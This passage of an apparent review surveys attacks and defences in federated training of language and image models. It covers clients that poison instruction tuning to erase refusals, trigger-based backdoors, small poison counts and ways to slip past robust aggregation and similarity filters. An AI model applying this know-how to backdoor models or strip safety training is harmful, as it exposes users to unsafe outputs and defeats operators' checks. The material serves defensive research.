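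Adversarial training increased the training time of the network for the news texts from about 3 minutes to 1 hour and 40 minutes. A server would need to do this training only once. The experiments don't cover chatbots that write free text, where an attacker's answer could be any string and the server would have no short list of probabilities to average.

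## What malicious clients do to federated language models

A client that trains on harmful requests paired with compliant answers can make the shared model stop refusing such requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate this. The attack is data poisoning, because the malicious clients train and upload exactly as instructed. They only had to swap one dataset for another, whereas Jiang and colleagues expected poisoning federated language models to require elaborate methods.

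### Three malicious clients among ten

Ten clients used LoRA to fine-tune Llama2-7B over 100 rounds. Each client held 500 examples. The server picked three clients at random in each round, and each of them took ten training steps. The seven honest clients trained on real conversations between users and chatbots, from LMSYS-Chat in one set of runs and WildChat in another. The three malicious clients trained on harmful requests with harmful answers. Some runs took these from BeaverTails, a public dataset that people had labelled for safety research, and others used examples generated by a language model. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

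The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used another language model to judge whether each response was safe. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a judging model scores answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the results when the honest clients used LMSYS-Chat. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates that are most extreme along it. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates keep resembling each other.

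| Server's rule | Safe responses, BeaverTails attack | Helpfulness | Safe responses, generated-data attack | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 66.15% | 4.19 | 66.15% | 4.19 |
| Average | 25.96% | 4.14 | 11.35% | 4.19 |
| Median | 23.85% | 3.88 | 13.65% | 3.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35% | 4.20 | 9.62% | 3.71 |
| Krum | 27.88% | 4.16 | 16.73% | 4.14 |
| DnC | 25.38% | 4.00 | 12.12% | 4.14 |
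| FoolsGold | 25.00% | 3.95 | 12.12% | 3.85 |

With plain averaging, the attack cut the share of safe responses by 40 to 55 percentage points but barely changed helpfulness. Testing the model only on ordinary questions would not have revealed the attack. The robust aggregation rules helped very little. Krum had the largest gain over plain averaging, at 5.4 points.

The test used plain harmful requests, with no added strings, role-play or other adversarial perturbation. After this attack, any user could often get a forbidden answer by asking for it, without having to search for the jailbreak that an aligned model normally requires.

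Even the model trained without attackers gave harmful responses about a third of the time. It had started without safety alignment and could learn to refuse only from the honest clients' conversations. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can stop a model from learning to refuse, which may be easier than removing refusals learned in earlier training.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on newer models, with the same numbers of clients, examples and rounds. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, 75.77% of Llama3.1-8B's responses were safe when there was no attack. The BeaverTails attack reduced this to 20.77% with two malicious clients among the ten, 14.81% with three and 7.31% with four, so the first two accounted for most of the drop.

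### Can the server recognise the malicious updates?

Ye and colleagues argue that malicious updates are hard to recognise because honest and malicious clients teach the model similar things. Both train it to answer requests directly and in detail, and they differ mainly in which requests they include. To test this, the researchers divided five datasets, two of them harmful, among ten clients, with two clients per dataset. In round 100 they measured the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The malicious updates did not form a visible group, and the defence Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

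Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on updates labelled as honest or malicious. The probe's input $x$ is the change in the LoRA matrices $B$ in the model's first layer, scaled to length 1. Its output is the probability that the update is malicious,

$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training sets $a$ and $c$. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. There are three versions of the defence:

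- The client version examines the final update that each client sends in a round.
- The step version examines the client's LoRA matrices after each of the ten training steps.
- The shadow version has every client train a second set of LoRA matrices, which never enters the shared model, and examines only those.

The table shows the share of safe responses when three of the ten clients are malicious, again for BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat. FLAME filters out updates that point in unusual directions.

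| Defence | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 75.77% | 96.15% |
| Average | 14.81% | 44.23% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.35% | 43.46% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58% | 59.04% |
| FLAME | 18.46% | 61.15% |
| DnC | 16.92% | 67.12% |
| Probe, client version | 65.96% | 56.73% |
| Probe, step version | 76.35% | 58.46% |
| Probe, shadow version | 77.12% | 96.92% |

The shadow version made both models about as safe as they were without attackers. In the Llama test, it flagged every malicious update and no honest ones. The other two versions worked well on Llama but did worse than Multi-Krum, FLAME and DnC on Qwen.

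The two teams' findings are compatible. A similarity score combines the differences in all parameters, while a trained classifier can concentrate on the few directions that separate the groups. Suppose an update has 10,000 parameters, each of which varies between clients with a standard deviation of 1, and malicious updates are also shifted by 10 along one direction. The expected squared distance is then 20,000 between two honest updates and 20,100 between an honest and a malicious one. The squared distance between honest updates has a standard deviation of about 280, so the extra 100 is too small to stand out. Along the shifted direction, however, the two groups are ten standard deviations apart, and a classifier that uses this direction can separate them. But the classifier needs labelled examples of the attack to find that direction.

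In the experiments in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), malicious updates were more alike than honest ones, because the attackers shared a goal while the honest clients had different data. The defence links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then measures how many links each client has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. The server groups clients by these measures and excludes those outside the largest group. The method classified 95.5% of clients correctly on average and wrongly flagged 2.33% of the honest ones.

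Chen and colleagues may disagree with Ye and colleagues because they studied different kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues studied backdoors, where all the malicious clients try to teach the model the same hidden behaviour. In the similarity test by Ye and colleagues, the four malicious clients had two different harmful datasets and no common trigger. An attacker who knows that the server looks for excessive agreement could presumably vary the data between its clients.

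Tao and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the probe. Every client must start from the same random LoRA matrices that the researchers used when training the probe, which is hard to guarantee outside the laboratory. A probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, or even on a different version of the same model. Updates also change as training goes on, so the client and step versions became less precise in later rounds. To limit this problem, the server stops updating their scores after round 20. However, a client that behaved honestly until then and later switched to harmful data would keep its good score.

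The labelled examples came from the same datasets as the attacks but were different entries, so the results don't show whether the probe would recognise a new kind of harmful data. The shadow version also relies on clients to train the second set of matrices, and Tao and colleagues describe no way to verify that a malicious client uses the same data for both sets.

None of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the probe and tried to evade it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls for this kind of test. Most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively, so the 77.12% for the shadow version is best read as a result against attackers who do not try to evade the probe.

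### Has robust aggregation failed?

Both safety studies conclude that the usual defences of federated learning do not stop this attack. But their main experiments were not a fair test of the robust aggregation rules, because the server picked only three of the ten clients in each round.

There are 120 ways to pick three clients from ten. If three of the ten are malicious, 21 of these samples contain two attackers and one honest client, and one contains three attackers. Attackers therefore have a majority in 22 of the 120 samples (18%), or about 18 of the 100 rounds. No rule that only compares the updates with each other can be reliable when attackers have a majority.

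| Malicious clients among ten | Samples with at least one attacker | Samples with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 71% | 18% |
| 4 | 83% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 50% |

Krum's guarantee never applied, because it requires more than $2f+2$ updates for $f$ attackers. With three updates and one attacker, each score would cover $3-1-2=0$ neighbours, leaving nothing to compare. The median and the trimmed mean have only a weak guarantee for one attacker among three, with $\kappa$ at 16 and 12 respectively. If all ten clients had taken part in every round, Krum's guarantee would have covered three attackers, since $10 > 2 \cdot 3 + 2 = 8$. Neither team reports safety results for that set-up.

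The probe assesses each update using what it learned from labelled examples, without comparing it to the other updates, so it can reject malicious updates even when they are two of the three in a round. If nearly all the updates in a round look malicious, the server skips the round and keeps the old model.

Ye and colleagues also ran the attack with 50 and 100 clients, still with 30% of them malicious, using generated data. With plain averaging, 11.35% and 9.42% of responses were safe, compared with 55.96% and 54.62% without attackers. With Krum, 10.77% and 14.04% were safe. These runs would be a better test if the server picked more clients per round, but they don't state how many it picked. If it still picked three, attackers were the majority in about 21% of rounds. If it picked 30% of the clients, attackers were the majority in about 2% of rounds with 50 clients and in even fewer with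 100, which is too rare for sampling to explain why Krum failed.

Chen and colleagues had all ten clients take part in every round, with up to four of them malicious, so client sampling cannot explain why the attacks succeeded. One of their backdoors made a model give negative answers when the input contained a trigger. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the simplest version of this attack worked 71% of the time with plain averaging, 77% with FLAME and 66% with FreqFed, another filter for unusual updates. It never worked with FedGraph. The comparison did not include the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, but their guarantees would have been weak anyway with four attackers among ten clients.

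The same experiments show that malicious clients can also undo existing safety alignment. The attackers tried to make Llama2-7B-Chat, which has already had safety training, comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With plain averaging, the simplest attack succeeded on 48% of requests with the trigger and 44% without it, so the model had stopped refusing many harmful requests even when the trigger was absent. With FedGraph, both figures were 1%. Chen and colleagues state that FedGraph consistently kept attack success below 10%, but in their own results one jailbreak backdoor still worked 21% of the time on this model.

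Other results suggest that robust rules give partial protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-Krum and DnC raised the share of safe responses by 15 and 23 points despite the small samples. *FedLNS* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as the share of malicious clients rose from 0% to 40%. Perplexity rose by 28% with plain averaging, 18% with the median, 17% with Multi-Krum and 3% with the paper's own defence. It rose more than with plain averaging under the trimmed mean (36%) and norm-bounding (48%). The data were spread evenly among the clients, which should favour robust rules. Even without attackers, though, the model trained with the paper's defence had a perplexity of about 1,247. That is equivalent to choosing among 1,247 equally likely tokens, so the *FedLNS* results are weak evidence about the much better models people use.

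Published tests therefore show that a server cannot rely on robust aggregation if it picks only a few clients at a time, which is a natural choice when training is expensive. They don't establish that robust aggregation fails against safety attacks when its conditions hold.

### What LoRA changes

The model uses only the product $BA$, so averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately, as servers usually do, causes an error. Suppose each matrix has a single entry. One client uploads $B = 1$ and $A = 3$, and the other uploads $B = 3$ and $A = 1$. Both updates would change the model by 3, but the server averages the matrices to $B = 2$ and $A = 2$, which changes it by 4.

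*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) reviews several remedies. One of them, FLoRA, stacks the clients' matrices instead of averaging them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{bmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 .$$

With suitable weights, this gives the exact average of the products, but the stacked matrices grow with the number of clients. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the error. These methods are meant to improve accuracy when all clients are honest.

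The mismatch also matters for security. A robust rule that compares uploaded matrices may treat two clients as far apart even though they propose the same change. In the example, the uploads (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a squared distance of 8, but their products are equal. In practice the clients start each round from the same matrices, which keeps this effect smaller. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on each matrix can miss harm in the product. The guarantees of robust rules have the same gap. If the server applies a trimmed mean to the entries of $A$ and $B$, the guarantee limits the error in those entries but does not directly limit the error in $BA$.

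The server can close the gap by multiplying the matrices and checking the product. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, this means comparing 256 times as many numbers per client. Giving all clients the same fixed $A$ removes the averaging error and also prevents a client from hiding anything in the interaction between the two matrices.

### Lowering accuracy without standing out

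Some attackers want the model to make mistakes rather than to comply with harmful requests. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can see some of the honest updates. The attacker learns how the values in these updates relate to each other, then looks for a false update that increases the shared model's error while its distance and similarity to the other updates stay in the normal range.

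Five honest and two malicious clients trained three models, with between 67 million and 500 million parameters, to sort news texts and questions by topic. On the news texts, accuracy fell by about 26% for Pythia, 10% for DistilBERT and 5.8% for Qwen2.5. On the questions, it fell by 13% for Pythia, 8.1% for DistilBERT and 11% for Qwen2.5.

The false updates overlapped with the honest ones on both measures. Updates built with Baruch and colleagues' older method were easy to spot because they were much closer to the average than any honest update. The new attack requires access to other clients' uploads, which an ordinary client doesn't have. Cai and colleagues also judged its stealth only by distance and similarity, so a defence that uses other information might still catch it.

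Training more parameters had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack. DistilBERT's accuracy on the questions under attack fell from 63.3% with a small LoRA update to 52.6% when all its parameters were trained. For Qwen2.5, raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 increased accuracy under attack from 53.9% to 60.2%. These results don't show that training fewer parameters makes a model safer in general, although it may make robust aggregation easier in theory.

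Several of the same researchers later developed a defence. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two clients. In each round the server does the following:

1. It multiplies each client's LoRA matrices and compares the product with the current global one, which gives the client's actual change to the model.
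2. It forms one group around each client, made up of that client and the ones with the most similar changes. Groups can overlap.
3. It trains a small neural network to combine information within the groups and then reconstruct which clients belong to which group.
4. It gives a client less weight if the network reconstructs its memberships badly or if its behaviour has changed since the previous round.

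A client's new weight is proportional to $p_k e^{-z_k/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is its share of the data, $z_k$ is its total inconsistency score, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the score rises.

With five honest and two malicious clients, this defence was between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative in each of four tests. The tests used two models, with about 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, and the same kinds of topic-sorting tasks. Li and colleagues give no accuracy figures for an undefended model, so it is unclear how much damage the attack would have done. The clients' weights are more informative, since the new defence reduced both attackers' weights almost to zero. Multi-Krum sometimes included malicious updates, even though two attackers among seven clients are within Krum's limit, and FoolsGold excluded one honest client for most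 of the training.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the attackers' share of the clients, the measure used in most of the experiments above. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

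The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Attackers therefore did not need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made the largest model much harder to poison.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they increased the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

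These experiments trained each model in one place, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to federated learning. The number of poisoned examples should matter in the same way if each client takes one step on all its data, but perhaps not if each client takes many local steps. A robust aggregation rule could also discard a change that appears in only a few clients' updates, however many poisoned examples those clients hold.

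If the result carries over to plain averaging, a large number of honest clients gives little protection against backdoors. If each attacker supplied one poisoned example, 250 phones would be about 0.003% of those that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model, far below the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning. However, the keyboard model is much smaller than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and the phones' updates are clipped.

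The finding probably does not extend to attacks that work without a trigger. The fine-tuning experiments always used as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, and increased only the amount of harmless data. Without a trigger, the model is trained both to answer and to refuse similar harmful requests, so the balance between the two should matter. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found that their Llama model generally became less safe as the share of malicious clients rose.

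### Repairing the model after aggregation

If the server can repair the damage attackers cause, it does not have to identify them. Ye and colleagues proposed that the server fine-tune the combined model after the last round on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. They used 1,000 examples and 500 training steps.

The experiments tested three sources of examples: an existing dataset, another language model, and the attacked model itself. In the last case, the server adds a warning to each harmful request, which often makes the attacked model respond safely. Training the model on these responses without the warning teaches it to refuse harmful requests even when no warning is given. The table gives the share of safe responses.

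| Source of the server's examples | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails attack | LMSYS-Chat, generated data | WildChat, BeaverTails attack | WildChat, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 25.96% | 11.35% | 12.31% | 5.78% |
| Existing dataset | 44.23% | 34.32% | 17.50% | 13.27% |
| Another language model | 84.23% | 83.08% | 82.12% | 72.50% |
| The attacked model | 72.88% | 72.69% | 57.69% | 62.12% |

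Examples from another language model worked best and made the attacked model safer than the one trained without attackers. Helpfulness rose slightly in one of the four cases and fell by at most 0.27 points in the others. The method also worked with 50 and 100 clients. After the server repaired the model, the aggregation rule made little difference, and between 82% and 88% of responses were safe under each of the seven rules tested.

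Much of the improvement comes from ordinary safety training rather than from undoing the attack. Without an attack, the same repair raised the share of safe responses for WildChat from 43.27% to 74.62%, while helpfulness fell from 4.75 to 4.24. The server also needs suitable examples, since an existing safety dataset gave weak results.

MT-Bench measures the quality of answers to ordinary questions but is not designed to detect over-refusal, so the repaired model might also decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. The safety tests again used only plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repaired model resists jailbreaks.

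They did not test backdoors either. A server that doesn't know the trigger cannot include it in its examples, and a model can refuse every plain request but still comply when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test realistic safety training and describe earlier evidence on its effect as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues, whom they cite, found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

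## Defending against both attacks in one system

Neither robust aggregation nor adversarial training protects a model against both attacks. A system can combine them by running adversarial training on the clients and a robust aggregation rule on the server. Researchers have tested this combination mainly on image classifiers, and malicious clients sometimes defeated it.

### Adversarial training on the clients

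Adversarial training needs examples to perturb, and in federated learning the clients hold them. In federated adversarial training, the clients therefore construct the perturbations too. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, describe theirs as the first study of this method. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the chosen clients.
2. Each client takes a small batch of its own examples and selects some of them to perturb, for instance half.
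3. It runs projected gradient descent on these examples against its own copy of the model, looking for the change within the limit that raises the loss most.
4. It trains its copy on the whole batch, perturbed and unperturbed, with the correct labels. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 with new batches.
5. It sends its update to the server, which combines the updates as usual.

The adversarial examples never leave the client. If the clients perturb every example, the system as a whole tries to solve

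$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le e} L(f_w(x+d),\,y)\Big],$$

where $D_k$ is the data on client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of its examples and $n$ is the total. This is the min-max problem of centralised adversarial training, with the data divided among the clients.

The clients do most of the extra computation. Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Zizzo and colleagues used 10 attack steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A client that perturbs half its examples therefore does about 6 times the usual computation with 10 steps and about 21 times with 40.

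LoRA reduces the memory and communication needed for adversarial training much more than the time. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured this on vision transformers, which are image models with the same basic design as language models. On the largest one, switching from training all parameters to a version of LoRA that keeps $A$ fixed and trains only $B$ cut the number of trained parameters from 292 million to 1.15 million and memory use from 11.4 GB to 3.3 GB. The time for one pass over the data fell only from 6,380 to 4,390 seconds, because the attack has to compute gradients back to the input however few parameters the client trains. Accuracy on adversarial examples hardly changed, at 62.2% with full training and 63.0% with LoRA.

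Training against a stronger attack takes more compute and shifts the balance between accuracy on adversarial inputs and accuracy on unchanged ones. When Qi and colleagues raised the strength setting of the training attack from 3 to 15, accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 61.5% to 57.4%.

### Lost accuracy and unstable training

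Zizzo and colleagues first tried an easy case, with 51 clients that held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. They then used FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Each client held one person's writing, and only three clients trained per round. In the table, ordinary accuracy is measured on unchanged images and adversarial accuracy on perturbed ones.

| Images | Adversarial accuracy, centralised | Adversarial accuracy, federated | Ordinary accuracy, centralised | Ordinary accuracy, federated |
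|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.4% | 69.4% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 38.6% | 35.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| FE-MNIST (characters by writer) | 37.2% | 33.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |

The losses were moderate, but the FE-MNIST result took a lot of tuning. Training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of their examples from the start. It worked when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300. Switching at round 400 instead made training much slower. Such settings are harder to find by trial and error when the server cannot see the clients' data than when all the data is in one place. A more thorough attack lowered the tuned models' adversarial accuracy on FE-MNIST by a further 10% to 20%.

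*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) reports that adversarial training gives lower accuracy on both unchanged and perturbed images in a federated system than in a centralised one. Averaging the two clients' models still helped in its experiments, since the combined model had a much lower loss on the full training set than either client's model alone, for both types of image.

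The losses can be far larger when clients' data differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and picked ten of them for each round. In one set of runs, every client had a similar mix of the ten classes, and in another set the mix varied so much that some clients had no examples of some classes. The last row shows DBFAT, their own method.

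| Training | Ordinary accuracy, similar data | Adversarial accuracy, similar data | Ordinary accuracy, uneven data | Adversarial accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.8% | 1.1% | 61.1% | 2.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.8% | 26.1% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| DBFAT | 72.2% | 29.0% | 52.2% | 27.0% |

With uneven data, standard adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 61.1% to 15.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The loss is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 46.8% ordinary accuracy for uneven data, even though the two comparisons nearly agree for similar data (58.0% in the second).

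DBFAT changes the clients' training in two ways. A client first counts how many attack steps it takes to make the model misclassify each example. If example $i$ in a batch takes $d_i$ steps, its weight is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

Three examples that take 1, 3 and 6 steps get weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so training concentrates on the examples that are easiest to attack. The client also adds a loss term that pulls its model's output on a perturbed image towards the shared model's output on the unchanged image. The shared model has learned from many clients' data, so it can correct some of the bias in a client's own data. In a separate test on uneven data, ordinary accuracy was 52.2% with both changes, 48.4% without the weights and 51.0% without the extra term.

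The difficulty probably arises because each client generates adversarial examples against its own copy of the model. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* that local training has already biased that copy towards the client's own data, so the adversarial examples carry the same bias and training on them increases it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, clients' models drifted further apart as the attack used in training got stronger. With five clients and data split unevenly between them, adversarial accuracy dropped sharply late in training, which did not happen in centralised training.

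In response, Zhu and colleagues have the server multiply the usual averaging weight of the clients with the lowest adversarial loss by $1+\alpha$ and that of the others by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This raised adversarial accuracy when all clients were honest. But if the server relies on clients to report their losses, a malicious client can gain influence by reporting a low one.

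### When malicious clients attack the adversarial training

A Byzantine client can attack the model's robustness to perturbed inputs instead of its accuracy on ordinary ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that attacks on training can make the finished model easier to attack, partly because many defences against perturbed inputs are part of training.

Zizzo and colleagues tested a combined defense in 2020 on small image classifiers. All 51 clients were supposed to do adversarial training, and as many were malicious as each aggregation rule was designed to tolerate. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the attackers used the method of Baruch and colleagues, which shifts every parameter slightly but stays within the spread of honest clients' updates.

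| Images and rule | Attackers | Adversarial accuracy, no attack | Adversarial accuracy, attack | Ordinary accuracy, no attack | Ordinary accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82% | 46.20% | 99.03% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 92.71% | 79.01% | 99.06% | 96.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 69.07% | 50.54% | 85.07% | 70.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 69.97% | 60.09% | 88.94% | 78.09% |

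On the digits, the attack on the trimmed mean halved adversarial accuracy to 46.20% but lowered ordinary accuracy by only 5 points. The true damage was greater, because 46.20% was the best result in any round and adversarial accuracy soon fell below it. A server that measured only ordinary accuracy would not have detected this, since the model still classified 94% of digits correctly. On the pictures of clothing, ordinary accuracy fell by 15 points, which would be easier to notice.

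Bulyan did better than the trimmed mean, but it faced half as many attackers, so the experiment doesn't show that it would protect a model better against the same attackers. With 24 attackers among 51 clients, this version of the trimmed mean averages only the three values closest to the median for each parameter. If all 24 send the same slightly shifted value, that value is often the median itself, and then all three values come from attackers. The standard trimmed mean also has a much weaker theoretical guarantee with 24 attackers, where the coefficient $\kappa$ of Allouah and colleagues is 432, than with 12, where it is 3.9.

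Krum had a more serious problem, because it uses only one client's update per round and a malicious client that it selects determines the new model. The standard robustness test did not reveal the damage on the digits, where the attacked model classified 81.99% of perturbed images correctly, compared with 81.82% without an attack. Under a different test with the same limit on perturbations, its accuracy was 0.29%. On clothing, the attacked model's accuracy was 67.41% in the standard test and 4.19% in the other. The attack also reduced ordinary accuracy on the digits from 97.41% to 88.42%.

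A model can therefore lose robustness without the loss showing up in ordinary accuracy or in a single kind of adversarial test. A server needs to measure both ordinary and adversarial accuracy, using several different attacks, including adversarial examples built on another model. Such examples reduced the attacked digit model's accuracy to 12.64%, so they would have revealed its loss of robustness.

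### Checking robustness with a proof

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the server certify the combined model on its own data before accepting it. Certification uses a mathematical proof, which is harder to fool than a test. For each image, the server computes what the network could output for all allowed perturbations at once.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5, and computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The first result must lie between 0 and 1.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5. The server computes such ranges for every layer in turn. If the correct class scores above all the others throughout the final range, no allowed perturbation can change the label. Simple ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, so Zizzo and colleagues used a more exact method that also tracks how the numbers depend on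 each other.

The experiments included rounds in which most of the selected clients were malicious. Of 500 clients, 175 were malicious, and the server picked five per round and took the median. At least three of the five are malicious in about 23% of rounds. The attackers waited for such a round late in training and replaced the model with one that had a hidden weakness.

In the standard test on digits, the honest model classified 92.0% of perturbed images correctly and two tampered models 95.2% and 94.1%, so the tampered models looked slightly more robust. But for perturbations of up to 0.1, the server could certify 91.4% of its images on the honest model and none on the tampered ones. At the full limit of 0.25, it could not certify any image even on the honest model, so it also compared estimates of the worst possible loss, which were about 33 for the honest model, 202 for one tampered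 model and 44,000 for the other.

The server accepts a new model only if each accuracy measure is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the worst-case loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round. Zizzo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew exactly which images the server would check. On MNIST, the attacker could imitate an honest model's worst-case loss on small sets of images but found no solution for 500 images in 72 hours, and the server used 1,000. The more images the attacker had to match, the more robust the tampered model actually became. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack didn't produce a working model.

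These networks had only a few layers, and certifying a single complex image could still take several seconds. The method also needs a fixed list of classes and a numerical limit on the perturbation. A chatbot doesn't choose its answers from a fixed list, and there are many ways to reword a request, so the server could not apply this check to it directly.

### Why the two defences can conflict

Robust rules work best when honest updates are similar, and adversarial training can make them less similar. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w = 1$ and predicts $wx$, and the loss is half the squared error. Two honest clients each have one example with $x = 1$, with a correct output of 0 for the first client and 2 for the second. Their gradients are 1 and −1.

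Now let each client move its input by up to 0.5. The first client's loss is highest at $x = 1.5$, where the error is 1.5 and the gradient is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$. The second client's loss is highest at $x = 0.5$, where the error is −1.5 and the gradient is $-1.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$. These moves increase the distance between the two gradients from 2 to 3 and their variance from 1 to 2.25.

Allouah and colleagues' limit on the lasting error, $4\kappa G^2$, is proportional to the variance $G^2$ among honest gradients, so it would also become 2.25 times as large for the same rule and number of attackers. The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly, which may not be true of the adversarial loss. A wider spread among honest gradients also lets an attacker using Baruch and colleagues' method send a larger false update without standing out.

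Byzantine-robust aggregation rules can also weaken adversarial training, because they discard or reduce the influence of unusual updates. A client with rare data may be the only one that can generate adversarial examples for that kind of input. If the server drops its update, the shared model misses this part of the training and may stay vulnerable to attacks on such inputs, even if its average robustness looks good. Zizzo and colleagues raised this concern in 2020 and left open whether one federated system could be robust to both attacks.

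Qi and colleagues compared honest and malicious updates from 15 clients doing adversarial training on different image data. One client had swapped the labels in its data. After ten passes over the data, they reduced each client's LoRA parameters to three dimensions and plotted them. Some honest clients had moved away from the rest, and the malicious client overlapped with some of these, so a filter based on distance would have removed honest clients along with it. Excluding all the outlying clients still gave better average accuracy than including everyone, but Qi and colleagues note that this loses what the honest outliers had learned.

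The overlap could be worse in federated language models because Chen and colleagues found that honest updates were more scattered than those of backdoor attackers. A rule that selects updates close to each other would therefore favour the attackers even without adversarial training, which could scatter the honest updates further.

The two defences do not always conflict. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST without attackers, adversarial accuracy was 90.9% with plain averaging, 92.8% with the trimmed mean and 92.7% with Bulyan. Krum lowered it to 81.8%, but Krum often reduces ordinary accuracy too. Discarding updates with the trimmed mean or Bulyan did no harm, probably because all clients had similar data and the remaining updates contained nearly the same information. The conflict should therefore matter most when clients' data differ a lot.

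### FedEAT and language models

FedEAT, by Pang and colleagues, combines the two defences in a federated language model. The clients do adversarial training on embedding vectors, and the server aggregates their parameters by taking the geometric median.

The method borrows the idea of perturbing embeddings from Xhonneux and colleagues, but applies it to each client's ordinary fine-tuning data instead of harmful requests. Each client perturbs the prompt embeddings and trains the model to give the usual answer anyway. This should make the model's answers more stable, but it doesn't directly teach the model to refuse anything.

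There is no simple formula for the geometric median of several vectors, so the server approaches it in steps. It starts from some guess $v_0$, such as the average, and repeatedly computes a weighted average of the clients' parameters $w_k$:

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k w_k / \|w_k - v_t\|}{\sum_k 1/\|w_k - v_t\|}.$$

A client far from the current guess gets a small weight. In the earlier example with nine honest values around 1 and a false value of −19, the plain average is −1. The false value is 18 away from that average and gets a weight of 1/18, while the honest values are about 2 away and get weights of about 1/2. The first step moves the guess from −1 to about 0.75, and further steps bring it to 1.

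Pang and colleagues tested the finished models with several attacks on their inputs. The table shows the average attack success rate, where 0 means no attack worked and 1 means all of them did.

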